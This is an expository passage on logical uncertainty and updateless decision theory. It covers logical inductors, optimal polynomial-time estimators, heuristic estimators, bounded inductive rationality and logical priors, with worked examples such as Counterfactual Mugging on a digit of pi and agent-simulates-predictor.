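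An agent may only suspect that `copy` is equivalent to the agent's own program. Even a slight suspicion can make paying better, but the agent can't find the probability that the two programs are equivalent by searching over policies. Their equivalence is a logical question, so the agent still needs a mathematical intuition to assign that probability.

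## Logical induction and other computable candidates

An agent that only suspects `copy` is equivalent to its own program needs a program that can compute probabilities for claims it cannot yet prove. The best-developed candidate is the logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues defined in *Logical Induction*. It is a computable sequence of probability assignments to sentences that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit.

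### Prices, theorems and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each day, a program sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. Traders can buy or sell shares at that price, and a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 0.75.

A theorem prover runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A world is plausible on day n if it makes all the published theorems true and respects "and", "or" and "not". It may still contradict arithmetic in ways that the published theorems do not yet rule out.

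A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can make only a small change to an order.

The value of a trader's position in a plausible world is its cash plus what its shares are worth in that world. The trader exploits the market if this value, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

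Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day 10, the trader can be down at most $4.50 before then. From day 10, the trader's shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world and it gains another 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

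This criterion is weaker than the betting argument for coherence. If the programmer sells a ticket for 50 cents and her program later prints 1, she still loses 50 cents, but a single loss does not count as exploitation. Her prices fail the criterion only if an efficient program can keep profiting from them without limit.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover of this kind. Their algorithm repeats four steps each day:

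1. Take more traders from an endless list, and scale down their orders so that each stays within a budget.
2. Add up all the orders to make one combined trader, whose orders depend on the day's prices.
3. Search for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.
4. Publish those prices.

As an original example, suppose two traders deal in a single sentence. At price p, the first orders 0.9 − p shares and the second orders 3 × (0.5 − p), where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 2.4 − 4p shares, which is zero when p is 0.6. At that price, the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. If the sentence is true, the first gains 12 cents and the second loses 12 cents. The second then has less money to bet, and so less influence on later prices.

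The third step works only because traders' orders change continuously with prices. If traders could buy the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, no price would balance their orders. A trader with continuous orders that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once. It guarantees that suitable prices exist but gives no method for finding them, so the algorithm tries one combination of fractions after another.

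### Learning a pattern before the programs run

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with a program, `prg`, that returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no proof covers all inputs at once. Each separate claim "`prg(n)` returns 0, 1 or 2" is provable by running `prg` on n. Suppose that this run takes 2^n days:

| Claim about | Day on which to check its price | Day on which the run ends |
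|---|---|---|
| `prg(5)` | 5 | 32 |
| `prg(10)` | 10 | 1,024 |
| `prg(20)` | 20 | 1,048,576 |

A trader could buy a share of claim n on day n if it costs less than 95 cents, then wait for the run to end before buying again. It never has more than 95 cents at risk, and it gains at least 5 cents each time. If the price of claim n on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n, the trader's gains would have no limit. In a logical inductor, the price can therefore be below 95 cents for only finitely many n. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1, so the price of claim n on day n approaches $1, however slow `prg` is.

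The prices of the three separate outputs also eventually add up to about $1. If the outputs follow a pattern that an efficient program can find, the prices eventually reflect it. If no such program can find a pattern, and half of the outputs are 0, the price of "`prg(n)` returns 0" approaches 50 cents. Similarly, the price of "this digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents for far-off digits if no efficient method predicts them. The programmer's probability of 1/2 has a similar justification if her week-long program belongs to a long series of programs whose outputs look like coin tosses.

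An agent could use this in Counterfactual Mugging. Suppose it faces a long series of such problems, and each time the predictor runs a translation of the agent's program. Claims of the form "S and `copy` return the same output" are each provable by running both programs. Their prices therefore approach $1, even on days when neither program has finished.

### Convergence, coherence and calibration

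The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying at 40 and selling at 60. The limiting prices are coherent for similar reasons. For sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove, the limit is strictly between 0 and 1, so a logical inductor cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Among all the claims in an efficiently listed series that had a price near 80 cents when their turn came, the proportion that are true settles near 80%, if it settles at all. It may not settle in a series like one Garrabrant and colleagues describe, where one unpredictable digit determines whether the next claim is true, another determines the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. Prices of 50 cents are reasonable throughout, but they look badly wrong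 after a long run of true claims.

Several theorems concern the market's own future prices. Today's price for a sentence comes to equal today's expectation of its price on a later day, so there is eventually no expected rise in price. Conditional on the later price being above 95 cents, today's probability for the sentence also comes to be at least about 95%.

These results hold even for sentences about the prices themselves. Suppose each day an agent returns "buy" exactly when the price of "the agent returns 'buy' today" is below 50 cents. No coherent probability would be correct here, but in a logical inductor the price approaches 50 cents and stays so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

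World programs that never stop raise a different difficulty. Arithmetic may not prove that such a program runs forever, and then the price of "it stops" never falls to zero. But the price of "it stops within f(n) steps" does approach zero for any computable f, however fast f grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit. They cite the many other properties that follow as their main evidence that the logical induction criterion captures part of what good reasoning about mathematics requires.

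### What happens on any particular day

All these theorems describe what happens eventually. A logical inductor would still be one if someone set every price to zero on day 23, or made any other change that affects only finitely many days. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the prices on the day an agent has to decide.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical induction gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It has to simulate more and more traders and search by brute force for prices that balance their orders, and it cannot focus on the claims that matter for a decision.

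Prices can be incoherent on any given day. If the prices of two sentences A and B and of "A and B" do not yet reflect how "and" works, "A and B" might cost 12 cents while B costs 1 cent. The usual formula for conditional probability would then give A a probability of 1,200% given B.

### From prices to M

To get M from a logical inductor, an agent has to write the possible histories as sentences that exclude each other and cover every case. It also has to choose a day to read the prices and a way to suppose each output. The obvious way is to divide the price of "S returns Y and the world runs as E describes" by the price of "S returns Y".

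These ratios need not add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional probabilities at 1, and they set every conditional probability to 1 when the condition has probability 0. Suppose an agent in Counterfactual Mugging assigns probability 0 to its own refusal. Conditional on refusing, each of the four histories then has probability 1, for a total of 4. Dividing by this total gives each history a probability of 1/4, including the two in which the agent pays.

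Garrabrant and colleagues proved that conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. This is useful if the sentence might be true. But if the agent will pay, adding "S returns 'refuse'" makes the theory contradictory. Once the theorem prover exposes the contradiction, there are no plausible worlds left in which a trader could gain more, so any prices meet the criterion from then on.

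The price of every output that S does not return goes to zero, so waiting for better prices does not help the agent. It has to use early prices, for which the theorems give the weakest guarantees.

Traders also have little incentive to correct conditional prices for outputs that the agent rarely returns. To bet on A given B at a conditional price of c, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and sells c shares of B. If B is false, the shares are worthless and the bet is void. If B is true, the trader gains 1 − c when A is true and loses c when it is false.

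If the agent never returns output B, all such bets are void, so no trader can profit by correcting a wrong conditional price. Suppose instead that the agent returns B once in 1,000 decisions, and that a trader gains 50 cents each time the bet counts. The trader then gains only 0.05 cents per decision on average, so it may take a very long time to become rich enough to move the price.

### Two obstacles to making decisions

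*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) credits Garrabrant with pointing out that an agent cannot simply maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities. One obstacle is that an agent never observes the results of actions it does not take.

Suppose an agent chooses between $5 and $10 every day, and takes whichever has the higher conditional expected utility. In some logical inductors, one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $5 yields a utility of 5 and that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent then takes the $5, so the first bet is accurate and the second is void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day, so the agent keeps taking the $5, even though no efficient trader can exploit the market.

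Giving money to traders who bet against the wealthy trader would not be enough, because the wealthy trader loses only if the agent actually takes the $10. A logical inductor would avoid this example if its prices were consistent with "and", "or" and "not" every day and gave probability 1 to everything already proved, because it is easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10. But an agent uses a logical inductor mainly for decisions whose results it cannot prove and has to predict from experience.

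Random exploration solves the problem of choosing between $5 and $10, because the bets on both actions then sometimes count. It fails when the world depends on the market's own prediction. Suppose the agent gets $5 or $10, plus $100 times the probability that the market gave to its taking the $5. If that probability is close to 1, an agent that takes the $5 gets about $105. But the prediction is the same whichever the agent takes on a given day, so the $10 always looks better by $5, and the agent learns to take it. If it explores by taking the $5 1% of the time, the market gives that action a probability of about 1%, and the agent usually gets about $11.

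The second obstacle is that a logical inductor has no obvious updateless form. Suppose an agent knows a random bit that a predictor does not, and again chooses between 5 and 10. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. If the predictor foresees the policy correctly, taking 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1 averages (5 + 110)/2 = 57.5, while always taking 10 yields only 10.

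An agent that decides by its current probabilities always takes ten. When the bit is 1, its action no longer affects what it would have done if the bit had been 0. When the bit is 0, it gains nothing from the prediction. Similarly, someone who wants to keep a secret may do better to refuse certain questions even when she has nothing to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing when she does.

An updateless agent with an ordinary prior could choose a policy using the probabilities it had before it learned the bit. A logical inductor's prices do not come from conditioning a fixed prior, so an agent using them has nothing equivalent to go back to unless it keeps the prices from some early day.

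### The smallest average error

Another way to judge probabilities is by their average error on a stated class of questions. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts with a car whose number plate reads 7614829. A friend offers a bet at 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime, but this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to about 22%. Taking the bet is sensible, but it loses because 7,614,829 = 271 × 28,099.

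Kosoy considers yes-or-no questions x drawn at random from a distribution that depends on a size k. Let t(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

E[(P(x) − t(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − t(x))²] + ε(k)

Here E is the average over the questions, and ε(k) becomes negligible as k grows. When questions can't be told apart, average squared error is lowest if the stated probability matches the true frequency. If 22% of the numbers are prime and no efficient test gives more information about which ones, always answering 0.22 gives an average error of about 0.17. Always answering 0 gives 0.22, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

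Under suitable conditions, optimal estimators are calibrated. Their values add for questions that exclude each other, and they multiply for questions that are independent in a certain computational sense. Under one of Kosoy's definitions of a small error, every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator if the estimator may use a short "advice" text for each size. The advice is the best short program for that size, and Kosoy's proof gives no way to compute it. For some problems, a program can efficiently generate random questions with unbiased estimates of their answers. An optimal estimator can then run every short program on a sample of these questions and use the one with the smallest error.

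A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, including those nobody can settle, but it is only guaranteed to become accurate eventually. Kosoy's estimators are guaranteed to be nearly as accurate on average as any efficient alternative, but only for questions drawn from a stated distribution.

As a source of M, the estimators have the same weakness with rare outputs. Kosoy proves that dividing one optimal estimator by another gives an optimal estimate of a conditional probability, provided the condition is not too rare. For example, suppose an estimator's average error exceeds the best possible by 0.001. If the agent refuses in half of the problems, the average excess error among those problems can be at most 0.002. If it refuses in one problem out of 500, the excess can be as large as 0.5. If the agent never refuses, the accuracy requirement does not constrain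 the estimates for refusal.

### Independence until an argument shows otherwise

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study a different kind of estimator, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It treats two quantities as independent unless one of the arguments shows a connection. Mathematicians already reason this way about conjectures. In 2012, for example, Tao used the presumption of independence to argue informally for the ABC conjecture in number theory.

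The translated-program case shows how such an estimator could supply M. Without an argument connecting S with `copy`, the estimator would presume that their outputs are independent, and the agent should refuse. If the list includes an argument that both programs compute the same function, the estimator no longer presumes independence, and the agent should pay.

Nobody has yet built an estimator that does this in general. Christiano and colleagues list coherence properties a good estimator should have, and report that no existing candidate has them all. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can formalise the valid uses of the presumption without also accepting spurious arguments. They suggest Boolean circuits, networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, as a simple place to start.

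*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates for some recognisable class of quantities were always 10% too low, it should already have raised them. Logical inductors have a similar property in the long run, since their prices come to equal their expected later prices. The paper also describes Neyman's work on other requirements, including respect for proofs and linearity, which means that the estimate for a sum is the sum of the separate estimates.

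Even an estimator with all these properties would leave two problems for M. An agent may suspect that `copy` matches its own program without an argument for it, and the estimator would need some way to take that suspicion into account. Respect for proofs also brings back division by zero once the list contains a proof that S pays.

### Learning the value of actions directly

In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent faces an endless sequence of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory uses no conditional probabilities and does not refer to the rewards other options would have given.

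The agent compares itself with a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for taking it. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its advice. On those tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

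An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one with little money can eventually afford another test. The auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses, and far less than the algorithm for logical induction. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no agent of this kind can run within the time limit they set for the hypotheses.

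This agent learns to take the $10. If it kept taking the $5, its estimates could not stay above 5 on average, so a hypothesis that promises 10 for taking the $10 would outbid it again and again. The agent would have to test this hypothesis, and it could not keep rejecting it because each test would pay exactly what the hypothesis promised. In a logical inductor, by contrast, a false belief about taking the $10 can survive because it is never tested.

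The theory also handles a case in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew what both options pay and took the better one would take the second exactly when it took the first, which is impossible. The second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the first.

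The agent learns to value bets on far-off binary digits of pi at 1/2 if the digits are unpredictable. It also learns to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's Problem, provided that doing so reliably pays more, even on tests. But these results hold only in the long run, and the theory does not provide the odds at which someone should bet today on Goldbach's conjecture.

It also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma or to defect almost all the time. In general, they can settle on or near any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. Dai's harder game has two good outcomes, (4, 5) and (5, 4), and the theory allows both.

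Counterfactual Mugging shows what the agent loses by judging each round separately. The following calculation is original. Suppose heads and tails each come up in half the rounds, and the agent always pays on heads. The predictor foresees this, so the agent ends each heads round with $0 and each tails round with $10,100, an average of $5,050. Now consider a hypothesis that recommends refusing on heads, and promises $100 on heads and $10,100 on tails. The rewards would never fall short of its promises, so the agent's own estimates must be at least as high in all but finitely many rounds. They therefore average at least $5,100, $50 more than the agent receives. This violates the first condition, so a boundedly rational inductive agent cannot settle on always paying.

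## Whether the probabilities should change as the agent computes

An agent's probabilities can change because it observes something or because it works something out. Dai's agent does not update on observations, so after the coin lands heads, the tails run keeps its weight of one half. But suppose a digit of pi replaces the coin, and the agent computes that the digit is even. M could then drop every history in which the digit is odd, or it could leave those histories at the probability they had before the computation.

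### A digit of pi in place of the coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) presents a version of Counterfactual Mugging in which the predictor computes a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, it gives the agent $10,000, provided it judges that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev, 2012) adds that the agent must settle on its decision algorithm before it can compute the digit, but will have enough computing power to do so by the time the predictor asks for money.

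Before the calculation, the agent gives each result probability 1/2, so a policy of paying gains ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing gains nothing. After the calculation, an agent that drops refuted histories compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so it refuses to pay.

When the digit is odd, the predictor has to judge what the agent would do if it were even, which is mathematically impossible. Nesov noted that a direct prediction cannot include the agent observing an even digit, because the digit is odd. If the predictor tells a simulated agent that the digit is even and lets it check, the simulated agent's calculation gives "odd". An agent can exploit this by using what it has computed, paying when its calculation gives "odd" and refusing when it gives "even". It then gets $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses nothing if it is even, an average of $5,000,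 which is $50 more than it gets by always paying. The two aims conflict only if the predictor supposes that the agent's calculation would also have come out even.

One suggestion in the discussion of Slepnev's post was that the predictor compare proofs. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", the predictor predicts that the agent will pay. An objector asked why an agent should suffer if the digit happened to have a proof so short that no statement about the agent could have a shorter one. The reply was that a digit this easy to compute is a poor substitute for a coin, because the agent would have known it in advance and would never have wanted to commit to paying.

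### The argument for a fixed logical prior

Slepnev was simplifying a problem that Dai had posed in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An agent that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, which gives it control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staples agent now asks for control. It points out that before either agent knew the digit, both would have agreed that whichever got control would hand it to the other, because a 50% chance of 10^20 is worth far more to each than a 50% chance of 10^10. Dai asked how far this reasoning should go, and whether the paperclip agent must also honour the deal it would have made if it had not known that 1 + 1 = 2.

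In the discussion, Slepnev put the case for honouring such deals as a series of steps:

1. A good decision theory does what it would have committed itself to doing.
2. Committing oneself is like writing a successor, a program that will act in one's place.
3. Suppose an agent that cannot compute the digit has to write a program that will face the mugging. The program will have all the computing power it needs, and the agent gets the resulting payoff.
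4. The agent has to supply only one bit, which determines whether the program pays if asked.
5. Supplying "pay" is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
6. An agent that gives each result probability 1/2 accepts this bet. Its successor should therefore pay, even after proving that the digit is even.

If the argument works, the agent needs a logical prior, a probability assignment over logical facts fixed before it computes them, and must keep using that prior to choose its policy. Slepnev himself found this startling. An agent with ample computing power may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4 and would still give up money for the sake of worlds where arithmetic gives a different result.

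Nesov disagreed and distinguished two kinds of discovery. An agent that opens a box and finds it empty learns that it is in one of the worlds where the box is empty, but it still considers and values the worlds where the box is full. An agent that works out a digit of pi learns what every working calculator in every world will show. Logical uncertainty is therefore about what the worlds are like, or even which worlds exist, while ordinary observation concerns only which of them the agent is in. After a coin toss, the agent can still have reason to pay for a benefit in the world where the coin landed the other way, but on Nesov's view, a world ruled out by calculation does not exist and has no value.

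Nesov also questioned the fourth step, since the successor's policy could depend on the digit. But the predictor asks for money exactly when the digit is even, so an instruction for what to do "if asked" already covers the only case in which the successor can pay. Nesov accepted this, but pointed out that being asked tells the agent something about the value of its whole policy, and updateless decision theory had assumed that observations never do this. Dai pressed him to consider the paperclip agent's position before it can compute the digit. An offer to replace it with a program that would later hand over control would look excellent to the agent, and Nesov could not say which decision theory would refuse it. He changed his mind more than once and said that he no longer knew the correct decision. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, he leaned towards not paying.

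The argument depends mostly on its first step. The later steps show what an agent that doesn't know the digit wants its successor to do, but the successor has its own reason to pay only if it ought to honour the wishes of someone who knew less. A participant in the discussion separated two questions that the argument combines. If the question is what kind of agent to build, a fixed logical prior is very likely the right answer. Dai was asking which decision theory to follow oneself, which is much harder to answer once one knows the digit.

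### When more computing power makes an agent worse off

An agent can also lose by computing too much when nobody asks it about pi. Dai described a case in 2009. Two players with similar algorithms play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first one's move. Take the payoffs from Dai's later version: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Suppose the second player is choosing between two policies, answering cooperation with cooperation or always defecting. Let p be the probability that the first player cooperates if the second reciprocates, and q the probability that it cooperates if the second always defects. Then

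EU(reciprocate) = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

EU(always defect) = 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Reciprocating is better when p is more than twice q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, reciprocating is worth 2.8 and always defecting is worth 1.4.

If the second player now has enough computing power to simulate the first and learn its move, it is no longer uncertain about the first player. So p and q are equal, and the logical correlation that made cooperation worthwhile no longer holds. If both are 1, defecting is worth 5 and reciprocating 3, so the second player defects. The first player expects this and defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

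In Dai's design, the mathematical intuition determines whether to run the simulation, and the agent does not optimise that choice. A rule against simulating would not be a good remedy, because in rock-paper-scissors a player who can simulate the other should obviously do it. The case also depends on the weaker player foreseeing that the stronger one will defect. Since the weaker player cannot simulate the stronger one, it would need a general argument that any player able to simulate it will defect.

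Gary Drescher found the same trouble in Newcomb's Problem. His predictor does not simulate the agent but relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent, on the other hand, can simulate the predictor. The payoffs are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

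Once the agent has worked out the forecast, it knows whether the predictor filled the box, and taking both boxes gives $1,000 more either way. The predictor can tell that the agent will reason like this and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. If the agent could not run the simulation, it could treat the forecast as depending on its choice, take one box and get $1,000,000. Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor".

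The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives a formal version in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. One can search all the proofs of Peano arithmetic. The other can search only proofs up to some length N, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to show that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. The agent looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The result depends on which of them uses which method.

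With the stronger axioms, the agent can quickly show that it takes one box exactly when Peano arithmetic proves that it does, which is exactly when the predictor fills the box. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking only the opaque box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes that box. Because its run is finite, Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent takes one box, and the predictor fills the box.

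Now suppose the agent and the predictor exchange methods. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can trace it and prove whether the box is full. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and still takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning within its length limit, so it leaves the box empty.

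A commenter pointed out that the losing agent does not know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably right for it. The commenter still worried that the agent proves that taking one box leads to $0 without also proving that it leads to $1,000,000. In these examples, the agent loses because it can determine the forecast without referring to its own choice, not because extra computing power is harmful in itself.

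Other players can take advantage of this. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Slepnev's 2011 game, in which a human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human. A human who knows this writes 9, and the agent, which sees the 9 in its simulation, can do no better than write 1.

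Nesov and Dai both noticed the similarity to the bargaining problem, where an agent also does worse when it takes more into account. Dai thought the right answer was clearer in "agent simulates predictor", because any agent whose reasoning leads it to take one box gets $1,000,000.

### Building a prior that leaves some mathematics open

Slepnev returned to the problem at a 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Christiano looked for a logical prior. They wanted an agent that would pay in a mugging based on a digit of pi but would still compute the digit if someone offered it a plain bet. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, Slepnev (2013) describes two failed attempts and then an idea that seemed to work.

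The pair first tried to build random theories one axiom at a time, as Demski did, but checking only for short proofs of a contradiction. This process can get stuck because a sentence and its negation may both lead to a short contradiction with the theory so far. They next gave each complete theory a quality, the probability that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement, and counted "A implies B" as true if "A and B" had the same quality as A. By this test, Peano arithmetic implies both that it is consistent and that it is inconsistent, because adding either claim to it gives a consistent theory.

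Their third attempt draws proofs at random, with longer proofs less likely to be drawn, and discards invalid ones. The probability that returning a leads to utility u is then the share of valid proofs that show "if the agent returns a, the utility is u" among all valid proofs that show "if the agent returns a, the utility is some value". For each a, the shares add up to 1, as McAllister required of M.

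The method also limits the damage from spurious proofs, which are usually long because they have to trace the agent's whole run to show that it never returns a. Suppose the chance of drawing a proof halves with each extra symbol. If the natural proof has 100 symbols and a spurious one has 120, the natural proof gets 2^20, or about a million, times the weight. Length does not always separate natural proofs from spurious ones, though, as the counterexample behind Troll Bridge showed.

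Random proofs also work in inconsistent theories. The agent can give weight 1/2 to Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "the billionth digit of pi is even", and 1/2 to the same theory with "odd" instead. One of these theories is inconsistent, but a proof of the contradiction has to include a computation of the digit, so it is very long and hardly affects the probabilities.

The remaining fault was that an agent weighting the two theories equally will accept a favourable bet on the digit without computing it. Slepnev fixed this in UDT1.5 with an idea from Dai's later algorithm UDT2, in which the agent chooses the next program to run instead of the value to return. The original figures below compare three programs the agent might run. In the mugging, the predictor supposes that the agent's own calculation gives "even". The plain bet wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is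 even.

| Program | Mugging | Plain bet |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Say no | 0 | 0 |
| Compute the digit and say yes only if it is odd | 0 | 5,000 |

The best program for the plain bet is to compute the digit, because the agent then avoids the loss. In the mugging, an agent that computed the digit would refuse when it was even, so the predictor would pay the agent nothing when it was odd. UDT1.5 chooses to compute in the bet and to say yes in the mugging, as Slepnev and Christiano wanted.

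Demski (2016), in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, wanted a prior with more structure. Demski's concern was that "dumb" updateless agents do not want to become "smart" ones, so an agent that improves its beliefs by proving theorems will conflict with its earlier self. Garrabrant had argued for the same conclusion in a different way. An agent that computes an even digit may be inside the predictor's simulation, where someone could have tampered with its logic, so it should follow the policy it would have endorsed beforehand.

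Demski asked for a prior that is ignorant of mathematics but updates properly on proofs. For example, exactly one of the sentences "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" is true, but an ignorant prior might give them probabilities of 60% and 50%. Once the prior is conditioned on the claim "somebody has proved that exactly one of these is true", the two probabilities should add up to 100%, provided the claim is correct. Demski calls this a naturalistic logical update because the proof counts as a fact about the world, whether the agent's own theorem prover or another computer found it.

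Demski again builds a theory at random, but tests consistency only in GLS, a logic of provability. GLS covers "and", "or", "not" and "provable", and includes the principle that whatever is provable is true. A random theory that contains "Q is provable" therefore cannot contain "not Q", which gives the property Demski wanted. A program can always complete the test, so it can compute the prior to any accuracy. The proof that no program can compute coherent probabilities does not apply, because this prior initially includes very little arithmetic. The more usual logic of provability lacks the principle, so a theory could contain both "Q is provable" and "not Q", and learning that Q is provable would not change the probability of Q.

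An updateless agent with such a prior can have a policy with an entry for what to do after proving that the digit is even. In a plain bet, this entry matters only in worlds where that proof exists. The prior gives "even" probability 1 in those worlds, so the agent declines to bet on "odd". In the mugging, the predictor makes the same entry matter in worlds where the digit is odd, so the agent pays. Demski hoped, but did not prove, that the agent would generally behave like an ordinary updating agent when nothing links its entries to other worlds in this way. He also did not show that the probabilities become coherent as proofs accumulate, or that long, fruitless searches for a proof lower a sentence's probability as they should.

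Slepnev was suspicious of conditioning on "Q is provable" when the agent could condition on Q itself. Demski answered that an updateless agent would remove a rule of conditioning on Q from its own code because, based on its prior, it does not simply trust whatever its future self claims to have proved.

### Whose ignorance, and from what moment

A fixed logical prior reflects what somebody did not know at some moment. One proposal in the discussion of Dai's problem used the programmer's uncertainty when she writes the agent, so the agent may be unsure of the millionth digit of pi if she is. This makes the agent's behavior depend on accidents. If the programmer gives "even" probability e, paying is worth 10,000(1 − e) − 100e, which is positive when e is below 100/101, or about 0.990. The agent therefore pays if she has no opinion about the digit, but refuses if she has run an unreliable program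 and come to think "even" 99.5% likely, or if she finishes the calculation the day before she writes the code. A commenter on Slepnev's post added that two updateless agents might fail to coordinate just because their builders fixed their priors at different moments.

The agent also has to fix its probabilities early, when they are least reliable. If it took its prior from an early day of a logical inductor, it could be permanently bound by probabilities that no trader had an incentive to correct.

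In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Alex Appel questions the supposition on which the problem rests, arguing that a false digit of pi would spread through all of mathematics. Appel also considers an agent that has seen enough digits to predict the distant one with confidence. If the agent's policy is to pay on a 0, it gains $2 when the digit is 1 and pays $1 when the digit is 0. If it gives 99% to the digit being 1, this policy is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1 = 1.97. If it gives 99% to 0, the policy is worth 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.97. The agent therefore adopts the policy only when it will almost certainly not have to pay. Appel calls this the best outcome, since the agent collects real rewards and gives up nothing for unreal worlds.

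The predictor can spoil this by altering both the digit and the agent's imagined probabilities. But Appel considers such a problem unfair, because the reward then depends on how an agent calculates rather than what it does.

Appel also uses an example to show how much an agent should learn before choosing a policy. A mugging depends on a random bit, with the same payoffs of $2 and $1. The agent may first look at an auxiliary bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which matches the first bit 75% of the time. Always paying is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5. Paying only if the auxiliary bit is 1 is worth ½ × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 0.625, so the agent should look. This holds if the predictor keeps the auxiliary bit at its actual value when it imagines the first bit being 0. If the predictor instead always imagines the auxiliary bit as 0, an agent that pays only after seeing a 1 never collects the $2,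 and it loses $1 whenever the auxiliary bit is 1 and the first bit is 0, which happens an eighth of the time.

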